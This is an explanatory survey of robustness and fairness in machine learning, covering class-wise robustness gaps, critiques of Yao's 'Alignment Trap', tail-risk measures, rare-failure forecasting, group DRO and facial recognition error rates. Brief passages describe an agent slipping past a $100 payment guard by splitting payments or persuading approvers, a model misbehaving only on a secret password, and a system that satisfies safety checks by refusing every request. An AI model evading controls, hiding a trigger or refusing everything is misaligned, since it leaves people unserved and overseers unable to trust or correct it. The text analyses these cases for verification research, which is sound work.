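Robust training reduces accuracy more for some classes of image than for others. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained networks on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each class. With ordinary training, the network got 11.3% of cats and 1.8% of cars wrong. Adversarial training raised these rates to 34.8% and 6.1%, so the gap grew from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. Cats also gained the least protection, as the network got 82.7% of them wrong under attack, compared with 34.3% of cars.

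Xu and colleagues explain this with two classes of points, one compact and one more spread out. Robust training treats the classes as closer together than they are. To keep total errors low, the model moves its boundary towards the spread-out class, which adds errors there and removes some from the compact class. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) found gaps between classes in ordinary models too, and adversarial training tended to widen them. It warns that an attacker could target a weak class, such as people in a self-driving car's camera images.

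Later methods have reduced the problem. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) trains a small network to imitate a larger robust one and makes it learn more from the classes where it does badly. Standard adversarial training gave 46.4% average accuracy under attack and 16.8% for the worst class. The new method gave 50.3% and 31.0%. A fairer comparison is with an earlier imitation method that made no adjustment for weak classes. It scored 51.3% and 25.5%, so the new method was 5.5 points better on the worst class and one point worse on average.

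In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) examined 22 robust models and found that the more robust ones tended to have larger gaps between classes. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models. The paper's main measure of the gap is the highest class score minus the lowest, so it would also grow if every class improved by the same proportion.

Robust training may affect groups of people differently from image classes such as cats and cars. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, tested two small models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. On unaltered data, the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners differed by about 18 percentage points, and robust training left this gap almost unchanged. Attacks widened the gap in ordinary models, and robust training prevented most of that increase.

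Rivas and Frank then added a limit on the gap during training. One setting roughly halved the gap under attack but lowered accuracy (averaged over high and low earners) by 3 to 5 points. The limit also reversed a different fairness gap in the small neural network, which had correctly identified high-earning men 9.9 points more often than high-earning women after robust training alone. With the limit, it identified the women 9.8 points more often. The result comes from only three training runs on one dataset, but it shows why evaluators should check more than one kind of error after a fix like this.

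### The claim that verification is intractable

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that verifying safety becomes intractable as systems grow more capable. The argument makes four assumptions:

- A capable system can implement any yes-or-no function on *m* inputs, and *m* grows with capability.
- A system counts as safe only if someone has proved that no input leads to catastrophe.
- A higher rate of unsafe outputs never means a lower risk of catastrophe.
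- The more powerful systems become, the less risk society tolerates, until the acceptable error rate approaches zero.

The central theorem is that deciding whether a system's error rate is within a limit ε is coNP-complete when ε is below 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. In that case, one unsafe input is enough to prove a system unsafe, but a method that could always confirm safety quickly would prove that P = NP. Yao's proof starts with a logical formula of *m* true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely whenever the formula is true. The system is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations of values, and checking that is a well-known coNP-complete problem.

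This covers much less than Yao's conclusion. One unsafe input out of 2<sup>*m*</sup> gives an error rate of 2<sup>−*m*</sup>, so a limit below that allows no errors. Yao thinks high-impact systems need an error rate of one in a billion. The theorem covers that limit only if *m* is 29 or less, and a computer can check all of those inputs, since there are at most 2<sup>29</sup>, or about 540 million. For larger *m*, the limit allows some unsafe inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply. Engineers could then support the claim that a system meets the limit with about three billion random tests, if none failed.

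Yao argues that random tests offer little assurance because a capable, misaligned system would search for the inputs where it can do harm. If that is right, only zero errors are acceptable, and the theorem applies. But the theorem rules out only a fast method for checking every possible system, including one built around a deliberately difficult formula. Developers can choose to build systems that are easier to check. Many problems with very hard worst cases are also easy in practice, as smoothed analysis showed for the simplex method.

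Real systems meet the assumptions only partly. The first assumption is reasonable, because large networks can memorize arbitrary answers and compute many formulas. The second is a choice of standard. The third can fail, because a system that makes many slightly harmful mistakes may be less likely to cause a catastrophe than one that makes a few severe ones. The fourth is plausible for very dangerous systems, but the acceptable error rate approaches zero only if the possible damage grows without limit.

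Another of Yao's theorems states that safe systems occupy zero volume among all possible settings of a network, so training would almost never find one. The proof contradicts itself because it defines a safety margin that changes continuously with the network's settings. If a system's margin is above the required minimum, it stays above the minimum under any small enough change to the settings, so the safe region has some volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random policies met a safety threshold. That rate is low, but it is above zero and applies to policies chosen at random, which is not how developers choose them.

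### Between the average and the worst case

An engineer who can't guarantee the worst case can still measure more than the average loss. A *quantile* is the loss that a stated share of cases doesn't exceed. Operators of large websites often measure response times this way, for example by the time within which 99% of pages load. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a stated share of cases with the highest losses, such as the worst 1%.

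Suppose system A has losses of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 16 and 70 in ten equally likely cases, and system B has losses of 8, 8, 10, 10, 12, 12, 14, 14, 16 and 16.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 12 |
| 80% quantile | 5 | 14 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 43 | 16 |
| Highest loss | 70 | 16 |

A is better by the average and the quantile, and B is better by the other two measures. The quantile does not reflect how bad the worst cases are. If A's highest loss rose from 70 to 700, its 80% quantile would still be 5, but its CVaR would rise from 43 to 358.

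For a loss *L* and a worst fraction α, CVaR is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L)=\min_c\Big\{c+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L-c,0)\big]\Big\}$$

For system A, with α at 0.2 and *c* at 16, only the loss of 70 exceeds *c*, by 54. The excess averages 5.4 over the ten cases, so the result is 16 + 5.4 ÷ 0.2 = 43. Cousins's Angel would produce the same figure if it could put at most a 50% chance on any one case. The result is the average loss when α is 1 and the highest loss when α is small enough.

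Conditional value at risk (CVaR) reflects only the kinds of cases engineers have sampled, and like any tail estimate, it is noisy when the sample is small.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers may test a language model on a thousand questions before releasing it to answer billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that such a small test would miss. A model's answers vary, so a question that gets a safe answer today may get a dangerous one tomorrow. For each question, the researchers estimated the probability *p* of a dangerous answer, even if the model had never given one. They then converted it to a score:

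$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$$

Statistical theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of questions. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) chance of getting a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 (10<sup>−4</sup>) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the chance will be about 0.2% for the riskiest question in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

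The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the question-set sizes they tested. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores did so 72% of the time. Underestimates matter most here because they would give developers false confidence.

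Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one dangerous answer can be high even if no single question is likely to produce one.

The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of questions, far less than the increase from a small test to billions of uses. They also assumed that later questions would resemble the test questions and that attackers would not adapt. The method would probably miss a model that misbehaved only when given a secret password, because questions without the password would give no sign of the danger.

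### Evidence that guarantees are feasible

A guarantee is most plausible for a narrow property that engineers can enforce from outside the model. Suppose an AI agent must never send more than $100 without a person's approval. Engineers could place a small program between the agent and the bank and prove that it blocks larger payments that no one has approved. If the agent can't alter or bypass the program, the proof holds however capable the agent is. But the agent could still send a hundred payments of $99 or persuade somebody to approve a larger one. Engineers would need more exact properties, such as a daily limit to restrict the small payments, and deciding what to prove would increasingly be the hard part.

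For properties that depend on the model itself, a convincing proof would cover every input in a stated set and the complete system that people use. Researchers would also have to report how well the system still performs its task, since a system that refuses every request can satisfy many safety properties. Proving the same property for larger models with little loss of accuracy would be good evidence against Yao's claim that capability makes verification impractical.

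The other methods need different tests. Adversarial training would look more reliable if independent attackers, using methods the developers had not trained against, repeatedly failed to break the model. One team could test transparency by planting hidden failures in several models and asking another team to find them without knowing how many there were. Developers could test the forecasts by publishing them before a release and comparing them with failures over the next billion uses.

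## Training for the worst-performing group: group distributionally robust optimization

Engineers who can't prove how a model will behave on every input can still train it to have the lowest possible error rate for the group it serves worst. The best-known method is group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). It grew out of robustness research, but many fairness researchers share its goal, so it looks like common ground between the two communities.

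### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on a dataset called Waterbirds. They cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds and trained a network to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The link between background and bird type is a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that usually predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes it right. A model that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly but misclassify every waterbird on land.

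A network with ordinary training relies partly on this shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues give its error rates on new images in their slides:

| Group | Training images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.4% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 5% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 21% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 40% |
| All, weighted by training share | 4,795 | 3% |

As with the mole model, the failure doesn't show up in the average. The 40% figure is a fairly good estimate because waterbirds on land make up a much larger share of the test images than of the training images.

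### One round of training

Group DRO minimizes the loss of the worst-performing listed group. With a weight for each group, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

where *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(θ) is the model's average loss on the training examples from group *g*, and *m* is the number of groups. The weights *q*<sub>*g*</sub> can't be negative and must add up to 1, so the maximum equals the highest group loss.

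The algorithm approaches this goal gradually by adjusting the weights and the model together. In each round, the program does the following:

1. It measures the model's loss on a few examples from the groups.
2. It multiplies each group's weight by *e*<sup>η*L*</sup>, where *L* is that group's loss and η (eta) is a step size. The weights of high-loss groups grow fastest.
3. It divides every weight by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
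4. It changes θ slightly in the direction that most reduces the weighted loss, which is called a gradient step.

Suppose there are two groups with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, equal starting weights and a step size of 1. The weights first become 0.5 × *e*<sup>0.2</sup> ≈ 0.61 and 0.5 × *e*<sup>1</sup> ≈ 1.36. Dividing by their total of 1.97 gives new weights of about 0.31 and 0.69, so the second group counts more than twice as much as the first in the gradient step. If the losses stayed the same, another round would give 0.17 and 0.83. Normally the second group's loss falls as training continues, and the weights stop changing once the two losses are equal.

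An earlier version of group DRO switched to the group with the worst average loss at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. They proved that their gradual version approaches the best possible worst-group loss when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), with the remaining error shrinking in proportion to 1/√*T* after *T* steps. Neural networks don't meet this condition, so the evidence for them is experimental. The method adds less than 5% to the running time, and the trained model doesn't need to know which group an input belongs to.

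### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues also used two larger datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the model classifies each person's hair as blond or dark. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training photographs show blond men. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the model predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are more common in the contradictions, so a model can use them as a shortcut.

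With standard settings, group DRO left worst-group accuracy at 41.1% on CelebA and raised it only from 65.7% to 66.4% on MultiNLI. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9%, although the paper's text reports no improvement.

Group DRO has almost nothing to correct when a large network fits every training example, because every group's training loss is then near zero and so is the weighted total, whatever the weights are. Ordinary training already gave at least 99.9% accuracy on the training examples of the worst group in each dataset. The failures occur on new images, because a network can memorize 56 particular waterbirds on land and still classify the next one by its background.

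Sagawa and colleagues solved this with stronger *regularization*, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. One form is a penalty on large parameter values, which they made 1,000 to 10,000 times as strong as usual for the image models. The other is early stopping, for which they trained the image models for one pass through the data instead of the 50 passes for CelebA and 300 for Waterbirds in the standard runs.

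A regularized model can't get every example right, so the training objective determines which ones it gets wrong. Under ordinary training, the errors are concentrated in the smallest groups. On Waterbirds, early stopping reduced the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0% to 6.7%, while group DRO with early stopping reached 86.0%. Regularization therefore helped the worst group only when combined with group DRO.

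Even with the strong penalty, small groups generalized worse than large ones. Accuracy on waterbirds on land was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for landbirds on land, the largest group. The researchers therefore added *C*/√*n*<sub>*g*</sub> to each group's loss, where *n*<sub>*g*</sub> is the group's size and *C* is a tuned constant. With *C* at 2, the best value for Waterbirds, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the group of 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss for the group of 3,498 landbirds on land. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

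The main comparison used the best settings found for each method. "Fixed weights" means showing the model examples from every group equally often throughout training.

| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, fixed weights | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
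| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. On the two image datasets, fixed weights that favored small groups produced more than 85% of the gain, and adapting the weights during training added the rest. On MultiNLI, fixed weights overemphasized the rarest group at the expense of the others, and the gain came from adapting the weights.

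### Users who leave a service that fails them

Group DRO uses the mathematics of robust optimization. Its uncertainty set allows larger changes than the usual sets around the observed data, but only in the proportions of the groups.

Group distributionally robust optimization builds partly on fairness research, including *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), which examines what happens when a company keeps retraining a model on data from its remaining users. Speech recognizers, for example, make more mistakes with minority accents. If people with those accents stop using the service, the next model has fewer recordings of them to learn from and may serve them even worse.

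In one version of their theory, the share of a group's users who leave equals the group's error rate:

$$\text{users next round}=\text{users now}\times(1-\text{error rate})+\text{new users}$$

Suppose 1,000 new users join each group every round, and the share of users who leave each round equals their group's error rate. A group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users, and a group with a 20% error rate settles at 5,000. Training that minimizes average loss will then give the first group twice as much weight as the second, which tends to widen the gap in error rates that made the second group smaller.

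This can happen even if the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size and a model that was about equally accurate for both. Chance differences left one group slightly smaller, the next model favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds hardly anyone remained in the smaller one.

Their remedy doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. It minimizes

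$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell-c,\,0)^2\big]$$

where ℓ is a user's loss and *c* is a cut-off. With *c* at 0.5, a loss of 0.4 counts for nothing, a loss of 0.7 counts as 0.04 and a loss of 1.5 counts as 1. With a suitable cut-off, this gives an upper limit on the average loss of any group above a chosen size. In the simulation, it kept accuracy for the smaller group at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on a program that suggests the next word as people type. They trained it on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, in various proportions, and had 1,000 paid online workers copy out tweets with its help. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised median satisfaction among those typing African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who would keep using the program from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard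 American English. The workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and the researchers used survey answers to simulate users leaving over time, rather than observing real departures.

The paper presents accuracy as a resource to distribute and cites Rawls's difference principle. It also acknowledges that Harsanyi's objections to Rawls apply to its own approach.

### Doing without group labels

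Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, which can be expensive. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) avoid most of that cost by training two models. They train the first briefly in the ordinary way, so that it learns the shortcut, and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They then train a second model on the same data with those examples repeated many times.

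On the Waterbirds dataset, the first model misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land. These birds made up only 19% of its mistakes, but that is about 16 times their share of the training data. Averaged over four datasets, the method closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO.

Just Train Twice still needs group labels for a small validation set, which researchers use to choose settings such as how long to train. When Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy, which needs no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. But on Waterbirds, 119 labelled images worked as well as the full validation set.

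Their method also did much better than training on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which focuses on whichever examples currently have the highest losses. That set kept changing during training and often contained few examples from the worst group.

### Throwing data away

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) used an even simpler method. They balanced the groups by discarding examples at random until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. An ordinary model trained on those 224 had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, compared with 87.1% for group DRO in the same study. Over four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 78.8% with balancing and 80.5% with group DRO, but balancing was about seven times faster. Group DRO had a clear lead only on MultiNLI, where it scored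 78.0% and the next best method scored 69.6%.

Idrissi and colleagues also got much better results from ordinary training than Sagawa and colleagues had. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Ordinary training then scored 85.5% on Waterbirds and 79.7% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% in the original study. Part of group DRO's original advantage on images may therefore have come from less thorough tuning of the ordinary models. Group labels mattered more for choosing a model than for training it. Without them in the validation set, every method lost at least ten points on average, and group DRO lost about 15.

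### Retraining only the last layer

A neural network turns an image into a list of features, which its last layer combines into an answer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) asked whether ordinary training fails to learn about the birds or learns about them but gives the background too much weight. When they tested an ordinarily trained network on Waterbirds images with the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%.

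The networks had learned what the birds look like, so only the last layer needed retraining, on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with published results for other methods. CivilComments, the fourth dataset, contains online comments that the model classifies as toxic or harmless.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
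|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matches group DRO and needs group labels only for the validation set, but it can't add features the network never learned. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) shows, in a simplified mathematical model, that worst-group error depends on both how much a model relies on the shortcut and how well it uses the genuine features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that on medical data last-layer retraining could help the worst group but left models susceptible to spurious correlations. Nguyen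 (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, trained the features and the final layers on separate parts of the data and reports results that compare favourably with group DRO.

### Minimax group fairness

Fairness researchers arrived at nearly the same algorithm. *Minimax Group Fairness* describes a game in which a "regulator" raises the weights of groups with high error rates, using the same exponential rule, and a "learner" responds with a new model. In every round, the learner finds the best model for the current weights, whereas group DRO adjusts its model by only a small step. The game produces a collection of models, and each prediction uses one drawn at random.

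If the learner can always find the best model, the worst group's error comes within ε of the lowest possible after (ln *K*)/(2ε²) rounds, where *K* is the number of groups. With four groups, that is about 6,900 rounds for a tolerance of one percentage point and about 280 for five points. Finding the best yes-or-no classifier is hard in general, so the researchers had to use approximate methods that lack this guarantee.

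A second version lets the designer set a maximum error rate for every group and then minimizes average error within that limit. This gives the designer direct control over the trade-off between worst-group and average error, which group DRO does not. Suppose the lowest achievable worst-group error is 10%, but reaching it means an average error of 9%. If a limit of 11% brought the average down to 5%, many designers would accept the extra percentage point of worst-group error.

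### Results from 2026

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared five correction methods under much harsher conditions. Most of the datasets had only 1,000 images, with 8 training images and 2 validation images in each of the smallest groups. Group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy in one of nine settings, but it beat last-layer retraining in seven. The strongest method overall, which Bender had helped develop, generates altered copies of images to break the spurious correlation and needs no group labels.

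If a group has two validation images, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so choosing between models is partly luck. On one dataset, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with correct group labels and 40.8% with labels that were often wrong. The study also applied group DRO to models that had already finished ordinary training, which is not how Sagawa and colleagues used it.

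In language model training, the groups may be sets of problems rather than groups of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts mathematics problems into groups by how often the model currently solves them, and moves a problem to another group as its success rate changes. One version of the method gives more weight to groups with high losses. Another gives some groups more attempts per problem while keeping the average number of attempts fixed.

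In tests on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, each version raised the share of problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts by about 10% relative to standard training, which would turn 50% into 55%. The method helps here because ordinary training spends too much effort on problems the model can already solve. In preference training, researchers have instead applied methods related to group DRO to groups of people, such as survey respondents from different countries.

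Group DRO no longer generally outperforms other methods. It still performs well on MultiNLI, but simpler methods match it on the standard image datasets, and newer methods usually beat it in Delzer and Bender's small-data tests.

### Whether group DRO unites robustness and fairness

The claim that group DRO unites robustness and fairness research is most convincing for CivilComments. In that dataset, toxic comments are more likely to mention groups such as Muslims or LGBT people, so a model trained in the ordinary way tends to flag harmless comments that mention them. Relying on this spurious correlation is a robustness problem, and it is also a fairness problem because it silences people who mention their own religion or sexuality. Lowering the worst-group error rate helps with both.

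Group DRO protects only the groups that someone has specified. The standard version can't handle overlapping groups, but a comment in a toxicity dataset can mention both women and Muslims. Liu and colleagues therefore used four broad groups, defined by whether a comment was toxic and whether it mentioned any listed identity. These groups don't separate comments about Muslims from comments about Christians, so the algorithm can't detect that the model performs worse on one than the other. *Minimax Group Fairness* allows groups to overlap, but a person still has to list them.

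Group distributionally robust optimization can still help when the list of groups is imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment without labels for who was male. Instead, they used a related label, whether the person wore lipstick, and four irrelevant ones, such as whether the person wore glasses. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above the 37.8% from ordinary training. Finding groups automatically is less reliable. Delzer and Bender used software that clusters images by which parts influenced the model's answer, and got no usable labels for sex in CelebA.

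The group a model serves worst may not be a disadvantaged one. In the CelebA dataset it is blond men, whom the model misclassifies as dark-haired. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that the high-loss users their method protects may differ from groups with a history of discrimination, and they call the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions.

Nor does group DRO make groups equal, so a fairness researcher who wants parity would have to add a separate requirement.

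Group DRO trains a model to be robust to changes in how common the listed groups are. It does not protect against an attacker who alters the pixels of a photograph, because the altered photograph may not resemble anything in any group. Liu and colleagues treat resistance to such attacks as a separate kind of robustness.

The method may even help an attacker who can tamper with the training data. Statisticians traditionally protect a model from bad data by ignoring extreme cases, while the method of Hashimoto and colleagues gives high-loss cases more weight. They point out that high-loss data planted by an adversary can look just like a minority group, and they leave open whether one algorithm can both protect unknown minorities and resist this attack. The aims of fairness and security therefore conflict here, even though they share the same mathematics.

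Group DRO also does little about rare catastrophes, because it averages losses within each group. Suppose one group of 1,000 people suffers a single disaster with a loss of 100, and another group of 1,000 suffers 200 ordinary errors with a loss of 1 each. Their average losses are 0.1 and 0.2, so the algorithm gives more weight to the group with the ordinary errors. If the training data didn't include the disaster, the first group's average loss would be zero.

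## Facial recognition errors read in three ways

Engineers, fairness researchers and security specialists have all measured the errors of facial recognition software. Their results can seem contradictory even for the same product.

British police use the software mainly for *retrospective* searches, after a crime. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a shop's security camera. The software compares it with about 19 million police photographs of people in custody, gives each comparison a similarity score and lists the closest faces. Operators can set a *threshold*, a minimum score for a face to be listed.

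The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) evaluates the Cognitec software used for these searches. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, searched for pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets among about 180,000 custody photographs, with roughly equal numbers of men and women from three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White). The database contained another photograph of the same person in 3,513 searches and no such photograph in the other 3,914.

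### A nearly perfect score

With no threshold, the correct photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, or 99.91%. It came second in two others, and in the remaining search the software couldn't process the picture. An officer who spent five seconds on each of the 180,000 photographs would need 250 hours to do one search by eye.

But the 99.91% covers only people who are in the database. Without a threshold, the software always lists its closest faces, so a search for anyone else produces a list made up entirely of the wrong people. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for an absent person that still return a match. A higher threshold lowers this rate but also loses some correct matches:

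| Threshold | Correct match found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

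An engineer who looked only at the first three columns might choose 0.80, which finds 99% of the people who are in the database and falsely matches fewer than 3% of those who aren't.

### Whose searches go wrong

At that threshold, a search for a Black woman who wasn't in the database returned somebody else about 10% of the time. The rate was about 0.04% for White people and 0.4% for Black men, so results by ethnicity alone would have hidden the difference between Black women and Black men.

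These estimates come from few people. The 9.9% is based on 60 Black women and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 15%. Each woman was searched for roughly ten times, and if the errors had been spread randomly across those searches, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points. It was larger probably because some women's pictures produced false matches repeatedly. The 0.04% for White people probably reflects a single false match, so any ratio that uses it is very uncertain.

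Ratios can also mislead by falling while error rates rise. The rate for Black people is about 140 times the rate for White people at 0.80, but only about four times as high at 0.70. An evaluator who wanted the smallest ratio would therefore prefer 0.70, even though a search for an absent Black person is nine times as likely to return a wrong face there as at 0.80, and the difference between the two groups grows from 5.5 to 39 percentage points.

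As the laboratory points out, a false match directly affects the people whose custody photographs come up, not the unknown person in the search picture. Those people usually share that person's ethnic group and sex, and they may become suspects. If police arrest one group more often, more of its members are in the database and exposed to this risk.

A fairness researcher concerned about false suspicion would favour a threshold of 0.90, where no group had any false positives. But at that threshold the software found 97.9% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91.3% of the White people and 86.9% of the Black people. A missed match may help a guilty suspect, but it can harm the victim or an innocent person whom the match would have cleared.

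### How the mix of searches changes the average

Suppose that 90% of searches for absent people show White people, 5% show Asian people and 5% show Black people. At a threshold of 0.80, the average false positive rate is

$$0.90\times0.04\%+0.05\times4.0\%+0.05\times5.5\%\approx0.51\%$$

A police force in a mostly white area could truthfully report an error rate of half a per cent, even if about 93% of its false matches came from the tenth of searches that showed Asian or Black people. If white, Asian and Black people each accounted for a third of the searches, the same software at the same threshold would have an average error rate of 3.18%, about six times as high.

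The laboratory did a similar calculation for a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers from each combination of ethnicity and sex, 34% of searches for absent people returned a candidate. The figure was 15% with a mix matching the population of England and Wales and 13% with a mix matching arrests. Black women make up about 1% of the arrests used in that last calculation but 9% of the wrong people at the top of the list, while white men make up 69% of the arrests and 29% of the wrong people.

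Switching from equal numbers to the arrest mix also reduces Black women's share of the people wrongly listed from 37% to 9%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of search pictures can matter more than the software's bias.

### Gender Shades and the American tests

The best-known fairness study of facial analysis is *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classified faces as male or female. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

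In a follow-up audit, *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released improved versions, which cut error rates for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women. This suggests that publishing results by group and naming companies can lead to improvements, although the companies might have made some of them anyway. These error rates don't carry over to police searches, because identifying somebody is a different task from guessing their sex.

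A 2019 study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 facial recognition algorithms. When comparing two photographs, many gave 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. NIST now also breaks results down by region of birth, sex and age. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells such software, cites a Federation of American Scientists comparison of false positive rates for the top-performing system as of March 2025. The rate was 358 times as high for women over 65 from West Africa as for men between 35 and 50 from Eastern Europe.

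The ratio of 358 compares two groups at opposite extremes, so it is a poor measure of typical differences. It also doesn't measure how common errors are. If the false match rate for the men were one in ten million comparisons, the rate for the women would be about one in 28,000. That might be acceptable for unlocking a phone, but a search that makes millions of comparisons could produce many false matches.

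### People who want the software to fail

None of the laboratory's volunteers was trying to fool the software. A security engineer would ask how it performs when someone is, which depends on the threat model. A suspect wants to avoid a match, a thief at a banking app wants to match a particular customer, and a passport fraudster may want a photograph that matches two people. Raising the match threshold makes impersonation harder but avoiding a match easier.

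The volunteers included a pair of identical twins. The software never mistook one for the other, but their scores against each other were as high as those for two photographs of the same person. The laboratory left these comparisons out of its false positive rates. That is reasonable for an average, since few people have an identical twin, but a security engineer would be particularly interested in them because one twin might impersonate the other without a disguise. A high false positive rate for a group also matters to security, because members of that group are easier to impersonate.

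*Spoofing* means showing a camera something other than a live, undisguised face, such as a photograph or a mask. The international standard for testing defences against it, ISO/IEC 30107-3, calls for separate results for each type of fake. Suppose testers make 100 attempts with each of three types of fake and succeed 1, 2 and 30 times. The average success rate is 11%, but an attacker who knew the results would choose the type that works 30% of the time. Testers also measure how often the system rejects genuine users.

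In 2023, NIST published tests of 82 spoofing detectors on nine types of attack. Some developers' software detected two or three types, but none detected all nine.

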